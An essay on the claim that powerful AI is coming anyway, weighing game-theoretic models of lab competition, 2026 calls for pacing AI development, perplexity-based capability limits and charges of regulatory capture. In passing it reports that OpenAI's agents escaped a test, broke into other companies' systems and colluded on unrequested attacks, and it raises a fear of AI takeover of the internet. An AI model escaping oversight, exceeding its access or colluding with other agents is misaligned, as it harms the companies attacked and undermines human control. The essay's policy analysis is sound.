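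How much a company's restraint would delay powerful AI depends on its position relative to its competitors. Suppose four companies would reach some dangerous capability in January 2028, June 2028, January 2029 and January 2030. If the slowest dropped out, the capability would still first arrive in January 2028, but if the fastest dropped out, it would arrive in June 2028, or later if the others had been learning from the leader. The leading company therefore has the weakest grounds for saying that its restraint would change nothing.

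People often respond to the weapons scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover does not think this helps. A country that disarms because the world would be better if all countries did so may be destroyed if it disarms alone.

### Right alone and wrong together

Each company can be right that stopping alone would achieve little, even if all of them would be better off slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma in its title, meaning that each company does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. The companies may instead be in an assurance game, in which each would prefer to slow down as long as the others do too. This table shows invented payoffs to one company.

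| One company's choice | Prisoner's dilemma: others slow | Prisoner's dilemma: others continue | Assurance game: others slow | Assurance game: others continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Continue | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company continues even when it is certain that its rivals will slow down, so only a penalty or a reward can change its choice. In the assurance game, its decision depends on the chance *q* that the others slow down. It should slow down too if

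5*q* > 3*q* + (1 − *q*),

which means if *q* is above one in three. That sounds easy to reach, but it gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If a slowdown needs four rivals who decide independently, the company has to be about 76% sure of each one, because 0.76⁴ is roughly a third. Every new developer therefore makes an agreement harder to reach, including a developer whose founders want to make AI safer.

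Amodei writes as though the companies are in the assurance game. He wants outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, and calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. If the companies are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, evaluators could expose a company that broke its promise, but someone would also have to punish it.

### Whether taking part makes AI safer

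Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which the company adopts a safety practice and competition pushes others to copy it. In one of his examples, he asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

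Glover would call this a spiral, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others join in. Spirals can go upward or downward. In a downward one, a few people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. Anthropic has some evidence of an upward one. Its main rivals soon adopted similar safety frameworks, and Amodei says the White House has since advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

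There is also evidence of a downward spiral. Altman helped found OpenAI so that Google would not lead AI development alone. Some of OpenAI's senior staff left to found Anthropic, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence. The founders of each new company could say that AI was coming anyway, and each new company made that more likely to be true for the next founder, so in this respect the argument is a self-fulfilling forecast. Competition has also weakened the safety practices that were supposed to spread. It was Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its central safety promise in February 2026.

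Nobody can check whether Anthropic has reduced the overall risk, because nobody can observe a world without it. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission, and that although it has surely made many mistakes, its record supports the strategy overall. He also says that the Race to the Top works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and still do some of the good it hopes for, which weakens the case for keeping up no matter what.

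### Critics of inevitability

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to how companies use the prospect of AGI. It called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by saying that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, AGI offers the best chance of solving the problem. Schmidt takes for granted both that politics will fail to solve it and that AGI will arrive.

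AI Now also thinks governments get "an excuse to sit on their hands" from the belief that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. It cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a warning. The United States spent a billion dollars on advanced computing and AI, partly because it feared Japan would dominate the field, and the programme failed by its own standards.

Governments also claim that AI is inevitable. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as an inevitable and hugely disruptive development, then announced how they would lead it. The futures they described differed a good deal, which would be surprising if the future were already fixed. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help to create these futures by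 investing large sums in them.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, suggests asking whenever someone calls a trend irreversible, "Is it truly a prediction, or is it a command?" An executive who tells staff that companies without AI will disappear is also telling them to use it. Tang draws on *Prophecy*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. By Tang's account, Véliz argues that prophecy is powerful because it shapes the future, not because it predicts it accurately. In Tang's example of a self-fulfilling forecast, a business owner believes that AI will replace 80% of the workforce and so dismisses most of the staff.

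Tang's question is most useful when the speaker has the power to carry out the forecast, as the owner and the head of an AI laboratory do. Tang's examples of beating a prophecy are less helpful. In the 1980s many people thought Taiwan could never develop a high-technology industry, and it now has TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. This shows that collective effort can defeat a pessimistic forecast, but the people who built TSMC were creating a technology rather than restraining one. An AI company could use the same story to defend its ambitions.

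The companies can also reasonably reply that a forecast may be true even if it helps them raise money, and that denying a likely development can be as irresponsible as exaggerating it. AI Now supported its doubts with a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers may still be right about AGI. But a government that took the survey as a reason to relax in 2025 would have been badly prepared for July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. An official who rejects a forecast because a company profits from it makes much the same mistake as one who accepts it because the company has expertise, since both judge the forecast by its source without looking at the evidence.

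### The requests for a slower pace

During 2026, AI companies and their staff began to ask for the option to pause AI development, which the argument from inevitability seemed to rule out. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. According to Willison (2026), the number of signatories later reached 1,324, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

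The employees asked only for the ability to slow AI development. OpenAI's response treated the need for a slowdown as more distant, saying that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would have to pace it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the preparations have to come first, because without them companies and governments will be unable to coordinate or will have to do it in much worse ways. This is the lead-time argument again, since the ability to slow down takes time to build.

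In mid-September Amodei wrote that it was time to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's escaped agents had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Kanchwala writes in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping.

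Amodei still thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense. He argues that models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. But this argument covers only how researchers would have used the time. Governments could have spent the next three years working out how to verify a slowdown, in which case the employees would not have had to ask for the tools to do so in July 2026.

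In November Amodei outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development. Under one provision, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company finished such a model every four months, a 75-day wait could lengthen the cycle by up to about 60%. The effect would probably be smaller, because the company could keep using older models for that work during the wait.

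Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in one respect on 30 November by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. That is a reason to limit capability itself as well as how fast it grows.

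### A limit based on predicting text

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed perplexity as the measure for a limit a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. For each piece of text, the model gives a probability *p* to the piece that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely options.

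Pachocki proposed that each company promise not to cross a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He also published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this concern.

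Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models that Kaplan relied on.

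| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Lower loss means better prediction. A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three models with almost the same loss have scores that differ by 22 points, and Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning. A company under such a limit could therefore train a smaller model first and rely more on reinforcement learning afterward, which may be less safe.

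The figures are a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki wanted to combine loss with other measurements. Kaplan would use a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic has struggled to define that last measure for its own safety policy. Compute would be no easier to use. Anthropic disclosed on the same day that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than California's legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP to train.

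### Who gains from a slower pace

In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control, often by keeping out new competitors.

Amodei's words partly support the charge. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and Karpf argues that Anthropic currently leads. But a rule delaying the use of much stronger internal models mainly restricts the companies that have them. A small firm far behind the frontier would have no reason to wait. The cost of audits could still hurt smaller rivals, depending on which companies the law covered.

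Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's role but wants a different response. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, says that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", and doubts that the industry should police itself. Glover's warning about the weapons scientist applies here, because someone who takes the job is less likely to be believed when they campaign against the work. But Altman and Musk might not have answered an essay by a professor who had refused to build AI.

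Even if Sacks is right about Anthropic's motives, a legislator can infer little from them about whether the current pace is dangerous. Those motives would be a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the law and decide when companies may go faster.

### What the companies have conceded

Amodei still claims that someone will build powerful AI. In November he called stopping or pausing its development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he no longer treats the speed of development as fixed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes figures on how much of the company's AI research AI now does. Anthropic would expect these figures to shift if companies coordinated on pacing, so it offers the present trend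 as a forecast conditional on continued competition.

Anthropic's constitution had similarly conceded in January that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway seems to mean that it is coming unless we agree otherwise.

The companies can also do more alone than this suggests. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, citing concerns about AI improving itself, and it has paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps show that a single company can choose its own pace, though it gives something up by doing so. How rivals respond will also provide some evidence about which game the companies are in. If they use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, while if they also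 delay, that would suggest an assurance game.

Altman and Brockman have made the boldest statement, that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2015 email, and closer to a principle Glover takes from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover is wary of this principle because other people may suffer when one person refuses to do something wrong. If OpenAI kept its word and a careless rival built superintelligence instead, humanity could still lose control. That risk was the original reason for founding companies like OpenAI. Altman and Brockman avoid the problem only if others make the same promise, and they say every leading developer should be willing to. OpenAI's safety framework still allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival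 releases a dangerous model first.

As more companies ask for limits, each has less reason to assume the others would refuse them. Some of the remaining obstacles are outside the companies' control. Amodei says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Any agreement with China also has to come from governments.

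The claim that abstaining makes no difference is least convincing when a government makes it. The United States can permit its companies to coordinate, require them to admit inspectors, and control exports of the chips their rivals need. It cannot decide for China, so it would need to estimate how quickly Chinese developers would catch up if American ones slowed down, and how much of Chinese developers' progress depends on copying American models. It cannot get either estimate from a forecast of the year AGI will arrive.
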